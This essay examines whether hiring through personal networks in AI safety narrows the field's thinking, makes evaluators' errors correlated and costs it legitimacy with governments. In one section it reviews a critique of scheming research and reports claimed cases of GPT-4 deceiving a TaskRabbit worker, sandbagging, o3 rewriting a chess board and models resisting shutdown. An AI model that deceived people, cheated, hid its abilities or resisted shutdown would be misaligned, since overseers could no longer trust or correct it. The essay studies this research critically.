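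The interviewers didn't separate people who had already succeeded from those still trying. Three interviewees had received career-transition grants or places on paid fellowships. Five had put their effort into independent projects, including companies and consultancies, and three more were considering it. Someone an employer misses may still stay in the field, especially if her own project succeeds.

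Seven of the candidates could no longer justify the effort. This resembles the model in which disadvantaged workers stop paying for training, though the interviews can't show that better hiring would have kept them in the field.

### Rejected and overlooked

A rejected candidate may have been less suitable than the person who got the job. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. If there is only one job, even a perfect process will turn away at least 19 of them. These rejections don't show bias against outsiders, but having so many promising applicants casts doubt on the claim that good applicants are always scarce.

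An impressive CV can also mislead. One organisation found that candidates with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background looked less suitable did very well, showing good prioritisation and independent judgment. An employer would have chosen wrongly there by hiring experienced outsiders on their CVs alone or by rejecting people with unusual backgrounds without a trial.

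Rejected candidates' accounts are rarely enough to establish why they were rejected. One applicant to a large EA organisation complained publicly of being turned down for insufficient value alignment despite a strong application. The hiring manager said this misrepresented the decision and agreed to let the applicant publish the full rejection email. The applicant didn't want to argue publicly over its wording. An outside reader can't tell whether the organisation rejected a better candidate for ideological reasons, found a better candidate, or explained its decision badly.

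Employers sometimes find outsiders easily. Another EA recruiter advertised for a copywriter and got roughly 200 applications, about 20 of them from people with good track records. The recruiter chose an experienced professional from outside the movement, and she did excellent work. But the organisation could afford competitive pay, and writing is easy to test. A small charity hiring someone to run its operations may have neither advantage.

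### Are there jobs that outsiders could fill?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) compiles about three years of posts and documents, collected in late April 2026, on what employers need. It reports shortages of senior researchers who can supervise others, experienced operations leaders, people who recruit and train for the field, and grantmakers. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire several more researchers, even if it has the money.

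Overlooking capable outsiders could explain how a field can receive hundreds of applications and still be short of people. MATS Research attributes cautious hiring to a shortage of supervisors, which someone who had managed research teams in another field might help relieve. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that research managers don't need to be great researchers themselves. If so, when the field misses a capable manager, it also loses the work of the juniors she could have supervised.

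Her lack of context would be a real problem in some of these jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers can usually hire from outside the field for finance and legal work, but usually want people who already understand the field for programme and talent management. For senior operations jobs, employers mostly find committed junior candidates or experienced ones who lack mission alignment. This could be a shortage of suitable people or a failure to recognise them, depending partly on how employers judge commitment.

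The same question came up about those who recruit and train people for the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that almost no pools of candidates with this experience exist outside AI safety, apart from EA community organisers. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because employers have no obvious group to approach and job titles don't identify them. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to the tens of thousands of people who do similar work in environmental, labour, religious and health movements.

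The commenter is surely right that people with relevant experience exist, but perhaps few of them understand AI risk well enough to advise others on careers in it. Employers could find out how long it takes to teach them, but they are unlikely to learn this by asking only people who already know the field.

Grantmaking is the clearest case of employers deliberately choosing commitment over experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Foundations often fill these jobs with junior people. One AI governance grantmaker defended this by arguing that agency and shared values matter more than experience, and that experienced outsiders don't always do well in the job. The grantmaker also argued that political advocates learn little from experience because they rarely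 find out which of their actions reduced the risk.

That argument is a better reason to pass over outsiders than a preference for friends, but it also limits what employers can claim about insiders. If feedback is too weak for an advocate to learn from twenty years of work, it is probably too weak for a foundation to tell after a year or two whether its young grantmakers have good judgment. The grantmaker who made the argument had entered the job early in their career, so they had a personal reason to find it convincing.

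The evidence of shortages has limits too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that a few sources supplied much of its information, and its author had been in the field for only four months. The section on grantmaking relies mostly on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and the other sections rely mostly on MATS. Its agreement with MATS Research is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. It also found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and little public information about the needs of governance organisations.

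Some employers don't report a shortage. The small research organisation that found its latest generalist through a referral may have enough good contacts to fill one or two vacancies a year. An employer's satisfaction is evidence against a shortage at that organisation, but it is weak evidence about whether an unknown candidate could have done the job better.

### Committed insiders fail too

Many people with strong ties to AI safety also fail to get jobs or training places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships, including some that don't fill all their places, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At these rates, someone who has studied the field for years and knows many people in it can still receive only rejections. An outsider's repeated rejections may be due to the same competition.

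Closure can occur even when employers reject most insiders. Suppose that among equally strong candidates, employers hire 6% of those with a personal tie to the field and 1% of those without one. A connection then makes a candidate six times as likely to be hired, but employers still reject 94% of connected candidates, many of whom will reasonably feel that their connections did nothing for them. To test for such a gap, employers would need to compare hiring rates for connected and unconnected candidates of similar measured ability. They already have many of the necessary applications and work-test scores, but no AI safety employer appears to have published such a comparison.

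## Whether shared networks produce shared beliefs and shared blind spots

Network-based hiring may also affect how people in the field think. Critics say that if employers mostly hire friends of friends, the field fills up with people who have read the same things, trust the same colleagues and overlook the same dangers.

Shared beliefs and blind spots could do harm in two ways. The field might explore too few ideas and at worst become an epistemic monoculture, in which most members share assumptions, methods and sources. Or organisations whose job is to check one another might make correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they have a common cause. A field can have either problem without the other. Ten research groups that all pursue one method can still catch each other's mistakes. Evaluators might all overlook the same danger even if the field that depends on them has 50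 research directions.

### How a field can settle too early

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Bacteriologists had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused peptic ulcers, and some doctors had reported treating ulcers successfully with antibiotics. After Palmer's study most researchers dropped the idea and worked on stomach acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows the bacterium responsible. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers. Each researcher who followed Palmer acted sensibly, since a large, careful study seemed to outweigh a few small reports, but because nearly all of them followed him, few were still doing the work that could have revealed his mistake.

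The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this kind of failure with a computer model. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's results. The model is easiest to follow as a story about doctors choosing between two drugs:

1. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + φ, but the doctors think the probability might instead be 0.5 − φ.
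2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. She prescribes it if her belief is above 0.5.
3. Each doctor treats n patients, looks at her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
4. The doctors repeat this until they are all nearly certain that the new drug is better, or until none of them prescribes it.

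If nobody prescribes the new drug, learning stops, because results from the old drug reveal nothing about the new one. When k of n patients recover on the new drug, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

[(0.5 + φ) / (0.5 − φ)]^(2k − n).

Zollman set φ at 0.001 and n at 1,000, so a doctor who gives the new drug to 1,000 patients can expect 501 recoveries. About one time in ten, though, she will see 480 or fewer. A result of 480 multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by about 0.85, so any doctor whose belief was between 0.50 and 0.54 gives up the drug. If all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky run can put off the whole group unless luckier results offset it. In a ring, where each doctor sees only her two neighbours' results, someone further round may keep prescribing the drug long enough to show that it works.

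The effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tested the model with many other settings. In a group of six, the ring's advantage was only about 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 53%. Larger groups and more patients per round also shrank it. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drug, the ring always found the better treatment but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group found it 99% of the time and took an average of 20.

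In other models the result reverses, and well-connected groups do better if some members try to push the rest towards a conclusion, or if everyone occasionally tests the option they think is worse. Researchers in a real field can't find out in advance which of these situations they are in, so Rosenstock and colleagues advise against using such models to recommend less communication. They prefer bringing in more researchers, collecting more data or getting some people to keep testing the unpopular option.

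*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* accepts that researchers need to disagree for a while before settling on an answer, but warns that whatever keeps them disagreeing can also stop them from adopting a successful theory quickly. *Better than Best* models a gentle way to prolong exploration, in which researchers copy a solution better than their own instead of always copying the best one available.

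These models mostly vary who sees whose results. They don't include hiring, which also changes the opinions a group starts with. If six doctors have random opinions, there is a 1/64 (1.6%) chance that they all start out favouring the old drug, and then nobody ever tries the new one. If one doctor instead hires the other five through friends, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing with her, the chance that nobody tries the new drug rises to 16% (0.5 × 0.8^5). She can avoid this by hiring one person who disagrees with her or by asking somebody to test the new drug anyway, and neither requires cutting off communication.

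### Teams that get stuck in the same place

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004) that a team can gain more from different approaches than from individual talent. Their simulated problem-solvers search a ring of 2,000 spots, each with a random value. In one version, each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. It uses each length to check a spot ahead, moves if the value there is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement. The next solver starts from that spot, and the team continues until none of its solvers can improve the result.

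Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best solvers with a team of ten chosen at random, and the random team usually found better solutions. The best solvers tended to search with similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. A weaker solver with an unusual step length could sometimes find an improvement when none of the best solvers could.

Hong and Page also presented a theorem to this effect. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it was false as stated and had little content once repaired. In effect, the theorem's "best" team consists of copies of a single solver, while the random team is so large that it contains every kind of solver needed to reach the highest spot. The random team wins because of how Hong and Page set up the contest. Thompson also thought their simulation showed that random search was useful, rather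 than diversity.

Thompson's criticism refutes the general claim that diversity beats ability, but not the more modest claim that similar people get stuck in similar places. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) reports that models and experiments consistently find a benefit from varied opinions or behaviour on hard problems, but little on easy ones that people can solve alone. He distinguishes this variety from demographic diversity, which has a more complicated relationship with opinion.

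Hong and Page assume that all solvers recognise a better solution when they see one. AI safety has plenty of hard problems, but its researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress at all, so an outsider with a new approach may find something valuable and fail to convince anybody. An outsider may also propose something that others tried and abandoned years ago, which is one reason for employers to care about a candidate's knowledge of the field.

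### When an eminent scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) offers some evidence on whether established circles keep newcomers and their ideas away. It compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figure was still alive.

After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the scientist's subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8% more. The non-collaborators' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these non-collaborators had not been active in the subfield before, so established rivals weren't simply taking over.

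Few of the dead scientists had held posts, such as journal editor or grant committee member, that let them block competitors directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. They were also slower to enter where the scientist's former collaborators formed a tight group or controlled funding and journals.

This is probably the best evidence that closure narrows a field's ideas, because it shows what outsiders did once an obstacle was gone. But the obstacle was a leader's presence, and the study didn't test different ways of hiring laboratory staff. The results also don't establish that the subfields would have done better without their stars, since the stars' own work had made many of those subfields worth entering. AI safety has prominent figures whose opinions count for a lot, and a newcomer may hesitate to contradict them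 even if she was hired through an open round.

### Five reviewers and one flaw

Suppose five reviewers check a plan for releasing an AI system, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they judge independently, all five miss it in 0.24% of cases (0.3^5). If they all share one view half the time and judge independently otherwise, all five miss it in about 15% of cases (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.24%). That makes them less reliable than two independent reviewers, who would both miss it 9% of the time.

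Correlated judgments are more harmful in safety checks than they were among the five employers who shared an opinion of a candidate. Those employers still made the same average number of offers. A safety check may need only one person to notice the flaw, and correlation raises the chance that everyone misses it.

The table compares the five reviewers with a group in which an independent outsider replaces one of them. The outsider is much worse at the job and misses the flaw 60% of the time.

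| How often the insiders share one view | Five insiders all miss the flaw | Four insiders and the outsider all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.24% | 0.49% |
| 10% of the time | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% of the time | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| 50% of the time | 15.1% | 9.2% |

The less accurate outsider is a better choice than a fifth insider if the insiders share a view more than about 2% of the time. An employer who compared the two on individual accuracy would wrongly choose the insider. The outsider's advantage disappears if she adopts the others' opinion after joining, or if they ignore her.

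Independent reviewers are also more likely to stop a sound plan. If each reviewer wrongly objects to such a plan 10% of the time and one objection is enough to stop it, five independent reviewers will stop it 41% of the time, compared with about 25% for five who share a view half the time. Independence is therefore most useful when missing a flaw would be disastrous and an unnecessary delay would do little harm.

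Reviewers can come to share a view without bias or favouritism. Economists illustrate this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your draws and theirs combined favour red or are evenly split. The other two announcements are slight further evidence for red. You therefore say "red", and so does everyone after you, whatever they draw.

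The group ends up relying on the first one or two draws, although every member has reasoned sensibly. According to Zollman, laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information this way, though people sometimes help the group by trusting their own draw. A government evaluator who reads a respected non-profit's report before examining a model is in the same position as the fourth person. Writing down a judgment before reading anyone else's would help, even if the evaluator and the non-profit's staff are old colleagues.

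### Who has worked for whom

The organisations that check AI companies share many staff and funders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In late 2025 Transformer reported that Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that Jacob Hilton, also a former OpenAI researcher, was running the Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers had come from leading AI companies. It had also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

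The organisations that train new researchers have overlapping funders too. MATS and ARENA, another training programme, get much of their money from a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. A researcher could train on a programme these donors fund, work for an AI company and then move to a non-profit that evaluates that company's models.

People who know how a company trains its models are likely to notice things others would miss, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled conflicts of interest in good faith. But better individual reviewers may not make up for correlated errors. Suppose experience inside AI companies cuts each reviewer's chance of missing a flaw from 30% to 20%, but five reviewers still share one view half the time and judge independently the other half. All five would then miss the flaw in about 10% of cases, compared with 8% for five fully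 independent reviewers who each miss it 60% of the time.

Real outsiders wouldn't be fully independent either, and nobody knows how often people from these organisations share a view. Staff lists and grant records show that they could influence one another, not that they make the same mistakes. Testing evaluators on planted flaws could provide better evidence. Suppose two evaluators from the same network each find 70 of 100 flaws hidden in test systems. If their errors are independent, both should miss about nine. If both miss 20, they may share a blind spot, or those flaws may be hard for anyone to find. A third evaluator from outside the network could help distinguish these explanations. If she is about as good overall and finds most of the 20, the first two evaluators' common background is a likely cause.

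### Agreement and criticism

In 2020 a member of the effective altruism movement warned that its preference for "value-aligned" people was weakening its ability to notice mistakes. The term usually meant more than sharing the movement's mission, and seemed to cover a whole outlook, including ways of reasoning, favourite authors and ideas about which problems matter most.

According to the essay, people who agree get more done in the short run because they spend less time arguing about fundamentals. But a critic's serious objection gets examined only if someone inside the group finds it plausible enough to spend time on, and in a group that thinks alike, nobody may. The author thought the movement's admiration for intelligence made this worse, because anyone who questioned an admired leader risked seeming not to have understood him. Leaders then hired and funded people who thought as they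 did.

The author relied on about five years of personal experience and admitted that data were scarce. The best figures came from surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the view that the best action is the one with the best outcome, compared with 23% in a survey of philosophers. But, as one reader pointed out, people who already hold that view are more likely to join a movement devoted to doing the most good. The gap therefore doesn't show that hiring or social pressure changed anyone's mind.

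Other readers defended some degree of agreement. One compared the part of the movement focused on humanity's long-term future to an interest group, which can advocate for one cause efficiently without representing every opinion. That argument is reasonable for a campaign but weak for an organisation whose job is to check other people's work. Another reader thought a young movement should start with strong agreement and become more open later, because the reverse is harder. A third had found that people closer to the work were more sceptical than newcomers. If so, surveys of the whole movement may exaggerate how much AI safety staff agree.

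In early 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists similarly complained that the movement welcomed small technical corrections but resisted criticism of its leaders, funders and basic assumptions. They mentioned an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author had used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won nothing. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, then collapsed. This is only one example, and it was chosen after the outcome was known. It also involved fear of losing future grants, which could silence people no matter how they were hired.

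Shazeda Ahmed presented research on AI safety's culture with several colleagues at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. They also argued that online forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions each helped to recruit members and produce the community's ideas.

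In one imagined case, a student joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people), follows online debates and only then takes a job building language models. She has adopted the community's main ideas before any employer considers her, so an employer would get the same beliefs whether it recruited her through an open hiring round or through a friend.

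Ahmed and her colleagues describe how a community can keep itself going, but their account can't show whether AI safety is unusually uniform. Most academic disciplines also have their own journals, prizes, career paths and favourite books. Judging uniformity would require comparing AI safety with other fields, and Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left other groups concerned with AI's harms for separate study.

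### Signing apes and scheming AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns about research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

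Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Funding for ape-language research disappeared after he published his results.

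Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in many papers on scheming. Researchers relied on memorable anecdotes, ran experiments without proper controls, failed to say what would count as evidence and described AI systems as if they had human motives.

In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, the researchers had trained or instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models tend to follow instructions. Another study found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this as evidence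 of cheating, but the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, and those might just have been bad moves.

They suggested a simple control for shutdown experiments. Researchers often give a model conflicting goals in a sinister story, such as finishing its task and letting someone shut it down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. The control is to repeat the experiment with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert alongside information that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, its behaviour in the sinister version is weaker evidence of a wish to survive.

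Summerfield and colleagues noted that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors in a close community whose members expected very powerful AI soon. They argued that such authors run a constant risk of groupthink. They also knew of no formal peer review of the main studies they discussed.

Their examples are good evidence that particular papers used weak methods. They acknowledged that not every criticism applied to every paper, that researchers in the field were good at sharing data and code, and that some had begun to use controls. They also took the possibility of scheming seriously. Better evidence of scheming may have appeared since, but it wouldn't fix the flaws in the earlier experiments.

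The evidence for a link to the authors' social network is weaker, because Summerfield and colleagues didn't compare these papers with work on the same question by people outside the community. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may see signs of it whether or not they know each other, and journalists and companies can reward dramatic results from anyone.

The history of ape research also fits the network explanation poorly. Several teams worked with different animals and still made similar mistakes, because they all badly wanted the experiment to succeed and had few safeguards against fooling themselves. Terrace had shared that hope, and once imagined Nim as his interpreter among wild chimpanzees, but he kept better records and did more to correct the field than any outsider. This suggests that an AI safety organisation should first insist on control conditions, and hire sceptics as an extra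 protection.

### Too many people on interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do, attracted so much money and so many new researchers that critics saw it as a fad. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

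Natural language processing researchers were frustrated that newcomers to interpretability paid little attention to mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering old methods, the publication Transformer reported. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

If these critics are right, some researchers have wasted time repeating work that a colleague from a neighbouring field would have recognised, a plausible result of not hiring outsiders. But a research direction may be popular because it is promising, and none of these comments shows that another method would have produced more for the same money. Hendrycks mostly blamed leaders and funders, who could make one topic fashionable even if every laboratory recruited through open rounds.

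In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was scaling back some of its interpretability work. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in a tightly connected field simply follows everyone else, though it doesn't settle whether interpretability deserved the investment.

A funder worried about crowding could set aside part of its budget for directions that most of its advisers consider second best. This would follow Rosenstock and colleagues' advice to keep testing unpopular options, without requiring the funder to decide whether the popular method is wrong.

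### Other sources of agreement

People in AI safety disagree openly about important questions. Some expect AI to match people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years, while others expect it to take decades. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) began its interviews by asking whether such AI would arrive and what the first system would look like. People also disagree about whether governments should pause AI development. Matthew Barnett argued publicly against an indefinite pause while working at Epoch AI, so at least one employer in the field tolerated that view. Some people take jobs at AI companies to make their products safer, while others think this mainly helps the companies build dangerous systems faster.

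A critic can reply that the people having these arguments share a set of assumptions. Two researchers who disagree about whether a dangerous AI will arrive in five years or 20 may both take for granted how it would be built and what goals it would have. Such assumptions are hard to find by listening to debates, because nobody questions them. Asking insiders and other AI researchers the same detailed questions would help, particularly if the questions covered why they expect danger as well as how likely they think it is.

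Some agreement is unavoidable in any field with a purpose. Nearly everyone who works to prevent pandemics believes that pandemics are dangerous, and employers would have trouble finding good staff who didn't. Such agreement becomes a problem only if people also have to accept a particular theory of how the danger will arise before anyone will hire them or listen to them.

People may also agree because they have seen the same evidence, and they will often be right. In most versions of the drug model that Rosenstock and colleagues tried, large, well-connected groups nearly always found the better treatment. But the evidence may be selective. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded far less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If companies filter what they publish, outside readers can all make the same mistake even if they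 have never met. Wider access to the companies' models would do more to correct that mistake than changes in hiring.

Many researchers got their views from the same books and essays before they had colleagues in the field. Prominent members of the field credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with drawing them in. Funding can also produce agreement, because researchers choose projects they expect donors to support. Replacing personal recommendations with anonymous applications would not remove either influence.

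An open hiring round can even make a field more uniform if it includes values questions that only people with a particular outlook will answer well. A director might find more disagreement by asking a trusted friend for the best critic of her research plan than by considering 200 applicants who had all prepared for those questions.

Shared beliefs and blind spots may also come from isolation after hiring. The AI researcher David Krueger asked people working on AI safety outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues. One common reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Someone hired through an advert could just as easily fall into the habit of talking only to colleagues.

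### Isolating the effect of hiring

To find out how much hiring contributes to shared beliefs, researchers would need to measure people's opinions at several stages. Suppose 50% of qualified people accept some disputed assumption about AI risk, compared with 80% of applicants to AI safety organisations, 85% of those hired and 90% of staff two years later. Most of the difference would then arise before anyone applies, as people choose which field to enter. Selection by employers would add five percentage points, and changes after hiring would add another five.

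Even the last increase could occur without anyone changing their mind. If 85 of 100 new hires accept the assumption and six of the other 15 leave, the share among those who remain rises to about 90%. Researchers would therefore have to follow people who quit and ask why they left.

The most useful comparison would be between people who joined the same organisations by different routes. If 85% of referred hires and 85% of open-round hires accept the assumption, network-based hiring probably isn't making these organisations more uniform, even though most of their employees agree. If 90% of referred hires and 80% of open-round hires accept it, network-based hiring might be. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 200 people from each route, so many organisations would have to take part.

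Such a gap could also arise because employers may use referrals for different kinds of jobs. A fairer test would randomly assign vacancies to the two hiring routes and give every candidate the same work tests and values questions. Directors might reasonably refuse to include jobs that involve dangerous information, so those could be excluded. Researchers would then compare the opinions of the people hired on their first day and again two years later.

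Testing for shared blind spots requires looking for correlated errors directly, because people with different opinions can overlook the same thing. An organisation could give pairs of new hires the same research plans with hidden flaws and count how many flaws both members of a pair missed. If pairs of referred hires missed more of the same flaws than pairs of similarly accurate hires from open rounds, that would be evidence that hiring through acquaintances creates shared blind spots. No AI safety organisation appears to have tried this, although it would need only some prepared plans and a few hours of each new hire's time.

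## What network hiring does to standing with governments and mainstream science

Critics argue that hiring through acquaintances makes it harder for an AI safety organisation to convince governments and scientists that its staff have no shared blind spots, even if that is true. Outsiders, they say, see one circle of people supplying advisers, evaluators and officials, suspect that it favours a particular answer, and discount its advice even when the advice is right. The circle then loses legitimacy, which is outsiders' acceptance that it is entitled to be heard or to make decisions.

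The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy with people who find it useful, and moral legitimacy with people who think it acts properly, for example because it follows fair procedures. It has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted. Few Americans question the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's authority to crash-test cars and publish the results. Safety testing of AI models is not taken for granted in this way, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out, and has depended on companies agreeing to take part. Suchman also observed that legitimacy depends on what an audience believes, so an organization can lose it without doing anything wrong.

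Hiring through acquaintances can make some groups trust an organization more and others trust it less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, examines unreleased models from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. If CAISI hires people who used to work at those companies, the companies may share secrets with it more readily, but a senator may distrust the hires because of their former employers.

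### How suspicion discounts good advice

Suppose a senator thinks that half of all proposed AI rules are worth having. An impartial adviser recommends 90% of the good rules and 10% of the bad ones, while a partial adviser recommends them all. If the senator thinks there is a chance q that her adviser is partial, then after hearing a recommendation she should put the chance that the rule is good at

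(0.9 + 0.1q) / (1 + q).

The table gives this figure for one adviser and for two who both recommend the rule, on the assumption that two advisers from the same circle are either both partial or both impartial.

| Chance that an adviser is partial | One adviser | Two from the same circle | Two from separate circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 25% | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| 50% | 63% | 64% | 75% |
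| 75% | 56% | 56% | 61% |

The senator discounts an impartial adviser's advice just as much, because she can't tell that the adviser is impartial. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of partiality, a second adviser from the same circle adds about one percentage point to her confidence, while one from a separate circle adds about 12. But if her adviser recommends against a rule, she can be 90% sure that the rule is bad, however suspicious she was, because a partial adviser would never recommend against it.

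Hiring causes this discount only if outsiders notice the ties between people and take them as a sign of partiality rather than expertise, and only if those ties come from hiring through acquaintances. A shared funder or former employer can raise the same suspicion about organisations that fill every job by open competition.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one of these fellows, and a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act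 of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro saw the arrangement as Silicon Valley's attempt to influence officials quietly from the inside.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places such fellows. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and its co-founder and senior programme director had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows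 for ideology and leaves their work to the host office. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that matter to their funder.

Offices from both parties evidently found the fellows useful, and many fellows got job offers afterwards, so Horizon had pragmatic legitimacy with the people it served. Stretton's moral objection was about who paid, and choosing every fellow by a blind-graded test would not have answered it. The case is therefore weak evidence about hiring through acquaintances, though the leaders' shared past at one think tank probably made the suspicion easier to believe. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation, which would give a senator who knew about them reason to trust Horizon more.

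### A bipartisan complaint about research

On 14 December 2023, members of the House Science Committee, led by its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, part of the Commerce Department, was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The members worried that the institute might fund outside organisations without any guarantee of transparent research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They also complained that AI safety findings were often self-referential, and that researchers hadn't improved them by answering outside experts' criticism.

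This complaint fits the critics' argument better than any other from Washington. Members of both parties made it, it came long before the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, and it described a closed circle of people citing each other. But the letter was about grants, and NIST could have met the members' concerns by publishing its criteria and asking outside experts to review the work, without anyone changing how they hire.

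### Paul Christiano at the Commerce Department

In March 2024 the institute was expected to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, NIST employees were outraged because they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity. Some had reportedly threatened to resign. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

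VentureBeat's story rested on two anonymous sources, described only as people with direct knowledge of the situation, so it is unclear whether they worked at NIST. A month later a reporter for Ars Technica, a technology site, called the story controversial and treated the staff opposition as rumour, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. No public resignations seem to have followed. Some employees may well have objected, but we can't tell from these reports how many did, or whether they minded Christiano's circle more than his opinions.

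VentureBeat also quoted Divyansh Kaushik, a policy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, credited him with pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He had also launched a leading effort to have third parties evaluate advanced models. Very few people had comparable experience, and most of them would have had similar ties.

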